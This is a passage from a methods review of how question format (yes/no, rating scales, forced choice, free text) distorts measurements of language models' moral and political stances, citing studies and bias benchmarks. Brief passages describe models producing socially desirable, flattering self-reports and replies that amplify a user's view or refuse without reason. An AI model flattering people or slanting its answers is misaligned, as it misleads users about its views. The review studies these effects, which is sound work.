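| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | +0.04 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | +0.26 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | +0.22 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | +0.42 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The ordinary test, which asks "approve?" and "oppose?" in both orders, missed Luna's pull towards affirming because it measures the word and the verdict only in combination. For Luna, the combined measure was −0.03. A pull towards the word "no" may have cancelled the pull towards affirming, or the pull towards affirming may arise only when labels stand for the answers. The results fit both explanations.

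The headline figures for both models need qualification. Sonnet 4.5's figures rest on partial data, since only 43% of its sets of yes/no prompts had a readable answer to every prompt, and its letter results cover 11 of the 18 dilemmas. Luna's +0.42 depends on how the researcher builds the opposite question. In a second version of the experiment, Huang replaced the whole question instead of one verb, so that each pair asked about two complementary actions, such as giving or withholding a drug. Luna's pull towards affirming fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, while its combined pull towards the answer "no" in the ordinary yes/no format grew from −0.03 to −0.29.

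Chance variation between runs does not explain the drop. When Luna got identical prompts again, it changed 14.4% of its answers, but these changes cancelled out and its average stance moved by only 0.001. So something about "approve" and "oppose" contributed to the +0.42. For the two Claude models, the full rewrite instead made the ordinary bias worse, from −0.74 to −0.94 for Haiku and from −0.91 to −0.96 for Sonnet.

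An earlier version of Huang's paper, which tested fewer models, concluded that the leading models had no pull towards either verdict. That no longer holds with the newer models added. The mix of pulls does not follow a model's age or size, so no standard correction can repair a published result from a single yes/no question. After a correction for the large number of tests, though, the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 at high reasoning had no clear pull of more than trivial size.

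### Agreement with ratings and free text

If one yes/no answer is unreliable, the average over opposite questions might be unreliable too. Huang checked that average against the same models' numeric ratings and free-text decisions, which don't contain a yes or no.

The difference between a model's ratings of the two courses of action, averaged over the 24 versions of the rating question, gives a score from −1 to +1 for each dilemma. Scores typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between versions, depending on the configuration. Each configuration's scores ranged over at least 1.35 points across dilemmas, so the version of the question affected the score much less than the dilemma did.

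In the typical configuration, 90% of the variation in the ratings came from the version of the question and 10% from repeating the same prompt. In 40% of the cases where a prompt was repeated, the model gave the same rating every time. A small margin of error based on repeats of one wording is therefore no evidence that another wording would give the same answer.

Agreement between versions is not enough either. Ratings from Nemotron, a small open model that Huang tested separately, varied by only a moderate 0.20, mainly because it rated almost every dilemma near the midpoint. Another small model, Qwen3.6-35B, did distinguish between the dilemmas, but its ratings varied by 0.40 without reasoning and 0.18 with it.

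Two judge models from different companies classified the free-text decisions. Both found a clear choice in 97.5% of the 23,035 replies. They never recorded opposite choices for the same reply, and all 159 of their disagreements were about whether a reply contained a choice. In Huang's blind check of 120 difficult cases, the judges were reliable about the direction of a choice but agreed with the human reader only 88% and 78% of the time on whether there was one.

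The stance measured by the balanced yes/no questions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the free-text choices, as high as the correlation between those choices and the ratings. Yes/no questions can therefore order the dilemmas in much the same way as the other two formats, provided that the researcher asks each question in opposite forms and combines the answers, because relying on one form distorts the result.

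The methods also found a real disagreement between models. In one dilemma, set in Rwanda, most models had a negative score for the sacrificial act, with an average of −0.67, while Gemini 3 Flash scored +0.99. Its ratings reversed correctly when the scale did, and it also chose the act in free text, so the format can't account for the difference.

The free-text prompt began "You must decide", so these agreements concern models that had to take a side. The 97.5% does not estimate how often models take a side when they can decline to.

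### Whether "no" to both can be an honest answer

Someone who neither approves nor opposes an act can truthfully say "no" to both questions. The calculation counts these answers as a contradiction and as a bias towards "no". Huang acknowledges that yes/no data alone can't fully separate neutrality from inconsistency, but gives three reasons to think neutrality does not explain the results.

Models nearly always chose a course of action when they answered in their own words. This is the weakest of the reasons, because the models were told to decide, and even a person who is neutral about an act can name a course when ordered to.

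The tendency to answer "no" also disappeared when labels replaced the words "yes" and "no". This is stronger evidence that the word itself mattered, because a neutral model could have used the label for "no" to express neutrality just as well.

The remaining reason comes from two configurations that were close to undecided on nearly every dilemma, Sonnet 4.5 on all 18 and GPT-5.4 mini on 17. If being undecided led to answering "no" twice, both should have done so. But Sonnet's pull towards the word was −0.70, while GPT-5.4 mini's was −0.03. Indecision alone therefore can't be the cause, though the two might still express it differently.

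The objection is stronger for political questions, because companies have trained many models to stay neutral on them. If a model answers "no" both to "Do you support a wealth tax?" and to "Do you oppose a wealth tax?", the most likely explanation may be that it takes no position. Asking both questions still helps, because it keeps a researcher from recording the first "no" as opposition. But if a model often answers "no" to both, the researcher should ask for free-text answers to some of the questions before calling the pattern a bias.

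The opposite question also needs to use a word such as "oppose" rather than add "not". Huang, Lu and Cai found that a "yes" or "no" reply to a negative question is hard to interpret.

### Where the pull is largest

The format matters most when a model is close to undecided. Huang describes this with a curve that turns the model's position into a probability:

*p*₊ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* + *m*)/*s*))

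*p*₋ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *m*)/*s*))

*θ* is the model's position on the act, taken from its ratings. *m* is how far the format shifts that position, and *s* sets how gradually the answers change from "against" to "in favour" as the position moves. A model with a small *s* gives nearly unanimous answers even when it leans only slightly.

If a model with *m* and *s* both equal to 0.2 is exactly undecided, *p*₊ is 73% and *p*₋ is 27%, so the format pull is 0.46. If its position is 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%, and the pull is only 0.04. The model is equally susceptible in both cases, but its firm position in the second hides the effect.

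A small format pull can mean that a model is not very susceptible to the format, or that its answers are too firm for the pull to show. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on almost every dilemma but showed hardly any pull in the yes/no questions. It is probably not very susceptible, although the margin of error leaves room for a modest effect. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. Its fitted curve suggests a pull towards the word "no" and an opposite pull towards the first position, both hidden by its firm answers on the other dilemmas. A researcher who checks for format effects on easy questions, such as whether slavery was wrong, will learn little about how the model answers contested ones.

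The same curve makes change harder to measure. If a researcher asks one yes/no question before and after altering the prompt, the format pull cancels out only if it stays constant. In the example, suppose the new prompt moves the model's position from 0 to 0.8. The stance from both questions rises by 0.95, but the score from "approve?" alone rises by only 0.52, because it was already too high at the start. The score from "oppose?" alone rises by 1.37.

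Huang tested the curve by predicting Haiku's yes/no answers to ten new dilemmas before reading them. The average pull towards the word was predicted to be −0.44 and observed to be −0.49. For position, the predicted average was −0.37 and the observed average was −0.32. These averages are close, but the predictions for single dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for position. Reusing the average from the old dilemmas would have predicted the position effect better than the curve did. The curve explains why susceptibility and observed bias can differ, but it can't yet be used to correct individual answers.

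### What reasoning changed

More reasoning generally reduced the largest distortions. The format pull was closer to zero with reasoning than without it, by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Claude Opus 5.

Reasoning did not reduce every kind of pull. When Sonnet 4.6 reasoned at its maximum setting, its pull towards the last position fell from 0.13 to 0.02, but its pull towards the word "no" remained. For Luna, the ordinary test showed almost no change across three levels of reasoning (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09), while the hidden pull towards affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then 0.22. A researcher who used only the ordinary test would have concluded that reasoning made no difference to Luna. In GPT-5.4 mini, some reasoning raised the format pull from 0.01 to 0.19, and more reasoning lowered it to 0.11.

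A model may not reason even when its setting allows it. At the low reasoning setting, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of its replies, Sonnet 5 in 99.1% and Luna in 60.5%. In another configuration, Sonnet 4.6 could use up to 8,000 tokens and used a median of seven. This supports the suspicion that some of the models in Madur's comparison of moral verdicts changed their verdicts so little because they had barely reasoned. Studies should report how many reasoning tokens a model used as well as the setting.

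Longer reasoning also made answers harder to extract. At its maximum setting, Sonnet 4.6 often put its answer in bold type with a full stop inside the formatting, and the strict version of the software that searched for "yes" or "no" missed it. That version could read only 65% of the replies. The share ranged from 44% to 78% depending on the wording of the question and the order of the options, and it was lower on dilemmas where the model was less decided. Huang recovered nearly all of the missing answers with a more tolerant rule, and the conclusions about this model held under both rules. Without that check, a study could have mistaken an effect of formatting for an effect of reasoning.

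### Yes/no and open replies to political statements

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, compared Llama 3.1 8B's yes/no and open replies to controversial political statements. They mainly studied how telling the model to answer as a liberal or a conservative changes its internal activity, and they collected the replies to check that its behaviour matched. The statements were 360 factual claims, on topics such as election fraud and climate change, and 300 personal actions, on topics such as abortion, gun ownership and labour unions. They came in opposing pairs, one that liberals would be expected to endorse and one that conservatives would.

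For the factual claims, the researchers asked "Is it true that" followed by the claim in both formats. In the open format, the model could reply freely, and a judge model classified ten replies per claim as affirming, ambivalent or denying. In the restricted format, the researchers asked for a simple yes or no and recorded one reply. Without a political persona, the model tended to endorse the liberal statements and challenge the conservative ones. Even with a conservative persona, it rarely denied climate change.

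The open and restricted formats can't give identical results for the factual claims, because only the open format has a category for ambivalent replies. A claim that gets five affirmations and five ambivalent replies in the open format may get a plain "yes" in the restricted one. One restricted reply per claim also can't show whether the model would give the same answer again.

The personal actions are harder to compare because the question changes along with the format. In the open format, the user only announced a wish to do something, while in the restricted format the user also asked, "Is this wrong?" The judge model counted practical help as endorsement and a refusal as a challenge. But a model can help someone do something without judging it morally acceptable, so a difference between the formats on these items might have nothing to do with the yes/no restriction.

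"No" also has opposite meanings in the restricted questions. It rejects a factual claim, but it accepts an action by saying that the action isn't wrong. A model that tends to answer "no", like the Claude models in Huang's experiment, would therefore look sceptical about political facts and permissive about political conduct. Researchers would need to rule out this tendency before treating a difference between those two acceptance rates as a finding about Llama's politics.

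The comparison between liberal and conservative statements is safer, because the same pull towards "no" affects both. In another made-up example, a model would accept 70% of the liberal claims and 30% of the conservative ones without the pull, which lowers each figure by 15 points. The acceptance rates fall to 55% and 15%, but the gap is still 40 points. The gap would change if the model's answers were firmer on one side's claims, because the pull affects firm answers less. Asking "Is this acceptable?" as well as "Is this wrong?", and "Is it false that" as well as "Is it true that", would measure the pull directly on each side.

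## Ratings and numeric answers

A yes/no answer records which side a model takes but not how strongly. A rating also records the strength, and usually allows a neutral answer. Many political and moral tests use a Likert scale, a set of options ordered from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Researchers number the options and average the replies.

Averaging ratings treats the steps between options as equal. Suppose one model always replies "agree" (4 on a five-point scale), while another replies "strongly agree" (5) half the time and "neither agree nor disagree" (3) the other half. Both average 4, but if the step from 4 to 5 reflects a larger increase in agreement than the step from 3 to 4, the second model agrees more strongly on average. Averaging also treats the midpoint as a view halfway between the two sides, although a model may pick it to avoid answering. Comparing two models'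 averages assumes that both use the scale in the same way.

### One view on three scales

Suppose a model rates "The rich are too highly taxed" many times on a five-point scale. It replies 2 ("disagree") 10% of the time, 3 (neutral) 60% and 4 ("agree") 30%. To compare scales of different lengths, a researcher can convert each rating to a score from −1 to +1:

score = 2 × (rating − lowest) / (highest − lowest) − 1

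The three ratings become −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and the average is +0.10.

If the midpoint is removed and all the neutral replies become "agree", the model disagrees 10% of the time and agrees 90%. On a four-point scale, where "disagree" and "agree" are worth −0.33 and +0.33, the average is +0.27. If "disagree" and "agree" are the only options, they are worth −1 and +1, and the average is +0.80. That is eight times the average with the midpoint, although the model's view has not changed.

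Cutting the options from four to two triples the score without any reply changing sides, only because a plain "agree" now sits at the end of the scale. The effect of cutting them from five to four depends on where the neutral replies go, which the five-point data can't show.

| Where the neutral replies go | Average on four points | Average on two points |
|---|---|---|
| All to "agree" | +0.27 | +0.80 |
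| Three to one for "agree", like the other replies | +0.17 | +0.50 |
| Half to each side | +0.07 | +0.20 |
| All to "disagree" | −0.13 | −0.40 |

When Presser and Schuman removed the neutral option in their experiments, people's neutral answers split between the two sides in the same proportion as the other answers, as in the second row. Even with that split, the two-point average is five times the original. Models' answers may not split this way. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested several effects known from surveys, including the expected shift to the weak "agree" and "disagree" options when a middle option is removed. None of the models, which are now old, matched the human pattern on every effect.

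### When a midpoint removes the finding

Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between two options and reported that it valued human lives differently depending on the country. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether this result depended on the lack of a neutral answer. They had GPT-4o compare lives in every pair of 11 countries, in both directions and three times each. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, the model favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" in 100% of the comparisons, so all 11 countries had the same score.

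GPT-4o ranked the countries when it was forced to choose but declined to when it had the option, which is strong evidence that the ranking depended on the format. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o has no preference, because a model trained never to rank lives by nationality would also choose the midpoint every time. The comparison is also inexact because Khan and colleagues averaged ratings, while Mazeika and colleagues fitted a mathematical curve to the choices.

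A midpoint answer can mean either a moderate view or a refusal to take one. Wachter and colleagues argue from research on people that a middle category is ambiguous and can't replace an explicit option not to answer. When a survey offers both a midpoint and "don't know", people without a view tend to divide between the two. To tell whether a model is moderate or evasive, researchers should therefore offer both options and count them separately.

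### Sixteen scales for the same texts

Ratings can also change between scales that all have a midpoint. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, score 1,700 sentences from US news for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity. They used 16 scales with 3, 5, 11 or 21 points. Half the scales ran from negative to positive, such as −5 to +5, and the other half had no negative numbers, such as 0 to 10. Half allowed decimals, and the rest allowed only whole numbers.

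Jo and colleagues converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 1 and compared scales that differed in only one respect. Switching between decimals and whole numbers moved a text's score by an average of 0.098, as did changing the number of points on the scale. Adding or removing negative numbers moved it by an average of 0.085. When they divided the range into three equal categories, such as left, centre and right, each kind of change put between 18% and 20% of the texts in a different category.

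Rounding explains some of this. A three-point scale with whole numbers allows only 0, 0.5 and 1 after conversion, so rounding evenly spread scores would move them by 0.125 on average. Removing decimals from a three-point scale moved the models' scores by 0.146. On a 21-point scale, rounding would account for only about 0.01, but the scores moved by 0.078. The rest includes any variation that would appear if the models scored the same text twice on the same scale.

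The effect was largest for toxicity, where 29% to 40% of the comments changed category, compared with 13% to 15% of the news sentences and 8% to 10% of the reviews. The models put about half of the comments in the most toxic category on signed scales with decimals, but 12% to 22% on the matching scales without negative numbers. They seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic" on both, although 0 is the middle of a scale from −5 to +5 and the bottom of one from 0 to 10. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment in which people also reacted to negative numbers, choosing the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10.

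A detailed scoring rubric that broke each concept into parts did not help, changing the sensitivity to the scale by at most 0.007. More reasoning reduced the average shifts in the three open models by only 0.006 to 0.016.

These models were scoring other people's texts, so the results apply most directly to a judge model that rates free-text answers. A researcher who has a judge place each answer on a left-right scale should repeat the scoring on a second scale. When a model gives its own opinions, the effect of negative numbers is the most likely to carry over, because it concerns how the model interprets the scale. This effect would probably matter more for questions about importance or harm, which run from none to a lot, than for questions about agreement, which has two opposite sides. But toxicity was the only one-sided concept in the study, so other features of that task may have caused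 its large effect.

The models put 44% to 67% of the news sentences in the middle category, but the prompt told them to choose the midpoint when a text gave no clear evidence of a leaning. This result probably doesn't apply to models giving their own opinions without such an instruction. A model that picks the midpoint in that case may be declining to answer.

Khan and colleagues tested opinions more directly. They gave five models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and varied the direction of the scale and whether the model replied with a number or the option's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, either change often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the populations of 15 countries. A study that found a model closer to Germany than to Japan could therefore have got a different result by listing the options in reverse order.

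Ratings can still be steadier than yes/no answers, as they were in Huang's moral dilemmas.

### Comparing statements instead of rating them

A respondent who rates statements one at a time can give every flattering statement a high score. Psychologists reduce this bias in personality tests by having people choose between, or rank, statements that sound equally good. They call this method forced choice, but it differs from requiring a model to agree or disagree with a single statement.

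Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, compared Likert ratings with forced choice on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 120 statements about openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In the Likert version, the models used a seven-point scale to rate how well each statement matched their nature as an AI. In the forced-choice version, they ranked three statements at a time. The three statements always described different traits and had similar social desirability scores, which the same six models had assigned.

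Both the ratings and the rankings gave the models high scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness and low scores for neuroticism. Conscientiousness and agreeableness scored almost the same in the ratings, but conscientiousness was clearly higher in the rankings for most models. Extraversion was low to moderate in the ratings and much lower in the rankings. Li and colleagues conclude that forced choice captures differences between models better, and suggest that the lower extraversion scores describe the models more accurately.

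The rankings also had higher consistency scores than the ratings (0.78 to 0.93, against 0.33 to 0.85), but the two scores measure different things. For rankings, the score measures whether a model keeps the same preferences when the three statements are reordered, and by its formula a model that ranked at random would get about 0.66. For ratings, it measures whether a model rates opposite statements in opposite ways. The lowest score, from Llama 3.1 8B, implies an average gap of about 4.7 points on the seven-point scale, as if the model had given opposite statements nearly the same rating. The model may have answered carelessly, but an AI might also honestly reject both a statement about loving parties and one about avoiding crowds.

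Li and colleagues could not show directly that forced choice reduces flattery, since nobody knows a model's true personality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) avoided this problem by having nine newer models answer as 50 invented characters with known traits. The models answered as each character first honestly, then to make a very good impression. They either rated 60 statements one at a time or compared the same statements in 30 pairs closely matched for desirability.

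With single ratings, the instruction to look good made all 45 scores more flattering (nine models, five traits each). With matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were statistically significant. This is good evidence that matched pairs limit deliberately flattering answers, though some models still gave them. The pairs usually recovered the characters' true traits less accurately than single ratings did, perhaps partly because they produced half as many answers.

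Comparisons have a cost that matters for political studies. Suppose one model would rate "taxes should fall" at 7 and "schools need more money" at 6, and another would rate them at 2 and 1. Both prefer the first statement, so a forced choice between the two records the same answer for a model that supports both policies and a model that opposes both. Okada and colleagues' statistical model describes each comparison by

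*η* = (*μ*R − *μ*L) / √2

where *μ*R and *μ*L are the respondent's hidden levels of endorsement for the right and left statements. Adding the same amount to both levels leaves *η* unchanged. The statistical model can estimate absolute levels only by combining many pairs that relate to the traits in different ways.

Simple scoring has no such remedy. In Li and colleagues' test, a statement ranked first earned one point, second none and third minus one, with the signs reversed for negative statements. When all three statements are positive, the points always add up to zero, so a higher score for one trait means a lower score for another. This arithmetic could explain part of the clearer separation between traits. Okada and colleagues warn that raw scores of this kind do not support valid comparisons between respondents. *It's All Relative* pooled 49 samples of people with matched tests of both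 kinds and found that traits were meaningfully less correlated under forced choice, though how far the scores depended on each other varied considerably between tests.

### The same ratings from people and models

People and models may use the same scale differently. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave people and eleven open models the same vignettes, short descriptions of a person in which several details varied at once. In one task, respondents took the role of a landlord and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. The other tasks were about hiring someone, accepting someone socially (seven points) and judging whether a wage was fair (eleven points). About 500 people took part in each task, and each person rated eight vignettes. The models rated every vignette 200 times with the scale labels in the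 usual order and 200 times with them reversed.

The details varied independently, so the researchers could estimate how many scale points each one added or removed. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower as tenants than men who were not trans. The chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B rated them 0.15 and 0.05 points higher, respectively. In the wage task, people tended to find foreign workers' pay too high, while some models tended to find it too low.

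Taken alone, these ratings suggest that the models favour groups that people disadvantage. Weeber and colleagues think that words such as "trans" trigger polite answers learned in training. As evidence, they report that the same models showed ordinary stereotypes in a multiple-choice test and, by some measures, when continuing sentences from Wikipedia. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test the effect of training directly, and a model could favour a group in tenancy decisions and still repeat stereotypes about it elsewhere.

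An effect near zero is hard to interpret. In the landlord task, every detail had almost no effect on the ratings from the chat version of Qwen3 14B, including the applicant's job, although people rated a waiter 0.27 points below a civil engineer. The model's near-zero result for trans applicants is therefore poor evidence of equal treatment. A researcher can check whether a model's ratings respond to the description by including a detail that ought to matter. In the wage task, people's ratings moved about three points towards "unfairly high" when the salary rose from 4,800 to 13,600 euros. A model whose ratings barely move in that case is not using the scale as people do.

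### Choosing the scale and what to record

To compare a model with survey respondents, the researcher should use the survey's number of points, midpoint and labels. For other aims, no scale length is best for every purpose. In Jo and colleagues' study, ratings on three-point whole-number scales agreed least with human ratings of film reviews. For political leaning they agreed best with the reference labels, but those labels had only three categories. Five or seven points with a midpoint are a reasonable start, and the researcher should repeat at least part of the study with another scale length. Two points are a poor choice for that check if the aim is to measure strength. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) found in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* that results from two-point scales differed most from the rest.

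A prompt that asks for a rating should list every point on the scale. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), a test of utilitarian moral views, adapted a questionnaire written for people. The original instructions named only points 1, 4 and 7 of a seven-point scale, while the adapted prompts list all seven. The prompts also come in two versions, one where 7 means "strongly agree" and one where it means "strongly disagree", and the score is the average of the ratings after converting them to the same direction.

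Averaging the two directions cancels a preference for high or low numbers, but it can also hide the fact that a model ignores the labels. If a model always writes 6, its converted answers are 6 and 2, and their average is 4, which looks like a neutral view. Researchers should report the result for each direction as well as the average.

The last choice is whether to record the most common answer, the mean or the whole distribution. The three records below are for the made-up respondent whose neutral replies all became "agree".

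| Record | Five points | Four points | Two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 0 | +0.33 | +1 |
| Mean | +0.10 | +0.27 | +0.80 |
| Distribution | 10% disagree, 60% neutral, 30% agree | 10% disagree, 90% agree | 10% disagree, 90% agree |

The most common answer goes from neutral to the end of the scale. The mean keeps more information, but it can't distinguish a model that always picks the midpoint from one that picks each extreme half the time. Merzlyakova and colleagues found that opposite extremes cancelled out in their averages. The distribution distinguishes these cases and lets later researchers calculate both the mean and the most common answer, so it is the record to keep.

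A model's probabilities for the numbers 1 to 5 provide a distribution of ratings, but they may not reflect its degree of uncertainty. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o a prompt describing a random draw from 98 blue and 99 red marbles. It gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, although the correct figure was about 50%. They also found that training models to follow instructions made the probabilities too concentrated. Those models are old, but a 99% probability for "agree" may likewise reflect this concentration and be a poor measure of how firm the view is. Varying the wording and the direction of the scale gives a better idea of the view's firmness than repeating one prompt.

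## Asking for free text and scoring it

Free text has no scale or list of options to distort the answer, but someone has to write the requests and sort long replies into categories. Both steps can change the measured stance, so free-text results need as much checking as restricted ones.

### Writing the requests

The safest way to get realistic requests is to use ones people have already typed. *IssueBench* began with 1.77 million opening prompts from five collections of real chatbot conversations. Filtering left about 32,100 that concerned political issues, and about 8,700 of those asked for help with writing. Four graduate students then replaced the issue in each request with a blank. They removed any words that gave the request a slant but kept the rest, including spelling mistakes. One user's request for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became "write me a poeem about",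 followed by the blank.

Researchers also have to decide whether to ask for a stance. A request for an essay about capitalism shows which side a model takes without being asked to, while a request for one about "capitalism being good" shows whether it follows the instruction. *IssueBench* reports results separately for neutral, positive and negative requests. The opinion pieces that Röttger and colleagues requested fall between these two cases, because the model had to take a side but could choose which.

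How far a reply leans towards the user's view also depends on the kind of help requested. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini with requests for writing, for information and for opinions. A neutral reply scored 0 and a completely one-sided reply scored 2. In one set of prompts, from users who favoured more immigration, the replies leaned the users' way by 1.82 points in writing tasks, 0.92 in answers to requests for opinions and 0.78 in answers to requests for information. The lean in the writing tasks comes mostly from following instructions, because those users had asked for a one-sided text.

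A model can answer the same request differently each time, so the researcher needs many replies per issue. The *IssueBench* experiments used 1,000 templates and collected five replies to each prompt. A researcher collecting fewer replies usually gains more from adding new requests than from repeating the same ones. In an extreme made-up case, half of all possible requests always produce a text in favour and the other half never do. With 100 requests, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, with either one or five replies to each. Spreading the same 500 replies over 500 different requests reduces it to about 4 points. A few repeats are still useful for measuring how much the model's answers vary by chance.

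### Sorting the replies

A coding scheme for stance needs a category for replies that take neither side. In a pilot for *IssueBench*, two researchers sorted 500 replies into five categories, from "only pro" to "only con", with a neutral or ambivalent category in the middle and a separate label for refusals. They disagreed on 14, which a third researcher settled. The final labels included 93 neutral replies and 60 refusals, so a scheme with only "for" and "against" would have lacked a correct label for about three replies in ten.

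The researchers then tried 13 language models as judges on these replies, with eight versions of the instructions. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, had an F1 score of 0.77, or 0.88 when they merged "only" with "mostly". Like Huang's judges, it was reliable about direction, almost never confusing "for" with "against". The 0.77 is probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the best judge using the same replies they used to score it. Setting aside some human-labelled replies until the judge is chosen avoids this problem.

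The boundary of the neutral category also affects the result. Under the *IssueBench* instructions, "mostly" applied only to replies that overwhelmingly favoured one side, defined as 90%. Chalkidis lowered this to 75%, because replies with a clear but weaker lean would otherwise have counted as neutral, so the percentages of neutral replies in the two studies are not comparable. As with ratings, researchers should report how many replies fell into each category as well as the average.

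### What counts as bias

Free-text studies define "bias" in different ways. *IssueBench* defines it as a consistent stance, meaning that at least half of a model's replies to neutral requests about an issue fall into the same category. All eight models tested, which date from 2024, met this criterion on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini met it on 180 of the 212, but its usual reply was neutral on 69 of these, so it leaned to one side on 111. Not every lean is a fault, since the issues include racism and domestic violence.

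The study also counts it as bias when a model doesn't take the side a user requests. On 167 issues, GPT-4o-mini usually wrote in favour when the request was positive, and on 197 it usually wrote against when the request was negative. On 77 of the 167, its usual response to the positive request also mentioned drawbacks the user had not asked for.

To measure partisanship, the researchers compared the models' stances on 20 issues with those of US voters, taken from the website iSideWith. They scored models and voters on each issue from −1 (all against) to +1 (all in favour). On average, the models were about 0.3 from the Democrats and 0.8 from the Republicans. But the voters could answer only yes or no, while the models could also be neutral, which pulls the models' scores towards zero. Part of each distance may therefore come from the answer format.

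A text can also lean politically through its vocabulary, without arguing for anything. Rozado found the 1,000 two-word phrases most typical of each US party in the records of Congress, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "illegal immigrants" for Republicans, and measured how often models used them. To test the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets. The results correlated at 0.80 with an independent rating of the outlets' politics, which is good evidence that the method can detect partisan writing. However, Rozado suggests the Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday language. If so, ordinary text would look slightly Democratic.

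Rozado also ranked 20 chatbots by giving this measure and the other three equal weight. The small Gemma 1.1 2B ranked as the least biased and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the most. Rozado acknowledges that a different mix of methods might have produced a different ranking.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers faults in how a chatbot treats its user as well as its topic. The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions that run from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. A judge model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each reply from 0 to 1 for bias. It looks for five faults:

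- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing without a valid reason

At worst, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than these older models. Replies were less objective on charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones.

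These scores measure the amount of bias, not its direction. A model that gave left-wing opinions half the time and right-wing ones the other half could score as badly as one that gave only left-wing opinions. Zero is also an unrealistic target, because even the reference answers that OpenAI prepared as examples of objectivity did not score zero.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. This figure depends heavily on how often people discuss politics with ChatGPT. If one reply in 1,000 were political (a made-up share), up to 10% of the political replies could be biased under this estimate.

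Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) mainly tests whether models help opposing political sides equally. Each of its 1,350 pairs of prompts asks for the same kind of help from the two sides' perspectives, such as a persuasive essay for each. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the two replies are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

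The small gaps between these models mean little. Claude, Grok and Llama were tested with their companies' system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic reports that these prompts can appreciably change the scores.

A model could write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax but favour the tax whenever a request was neutral. It would score well on Anthropic's main measure and show a clear lean in *IssueBench*, and both results would be correct.

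Equally helpful replies can still differ in their rhetoric. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* uses paired topics, such as socialism and capitalism, and scores the replies separately for balanced rhetoric and for helpfulness. Of seven leading models, Mistral Medium 3.5 ranked second on helpfulness (82.9%) but sixth on balance (31.1%). The helpfulness score averages over both sides, so a model that scored 100% for one side and 50% for the other would get the same 75% as a model that scored 75% for each. A researcher interested in unequal help should also report the gap between the two sides.

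Readers can also judge slant. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in how models discussed contentious topics. Because readers from both parties agreed, it is less likely that they imagined the slant out of partisanship, though readers can perceive slant even in an accurate text.

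### When the request supplies the stance

A free-text request can suggest an answer just as a list of options can. Chalkidis compared two sets of prompts about six contested topics. One set came from inserting a phrase about the topic into templates, as in *IssueBench*. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the other set in full, with real prompts as examples. Both sets contained neutral and one-sided prompts, and three judge models scored the replies from −2 to +2.

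For the neutral prompts, GPT 5.4 mini's average scores were 0.48 points from the midpoint with templates and 0.07 with generated prompts. Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85% of the total difference between the methods. When the neutral prompts asked for information about climate change, the average score was −1.63 with templates, close to the extreme in favour of urgent action, and −0.39 with generated prompts. xAI's Grok 4.3 showed a similar pattern.

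Chalkidis attributes the difference mainly to the inserted phrases. The phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response" may have implied to the model that the problem is severe, and "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" may have implied that the invasion is unjustified. Such hints are hard to avoid because each phrase had to fit grammatically into every template and have both neutral and one-sided versions.

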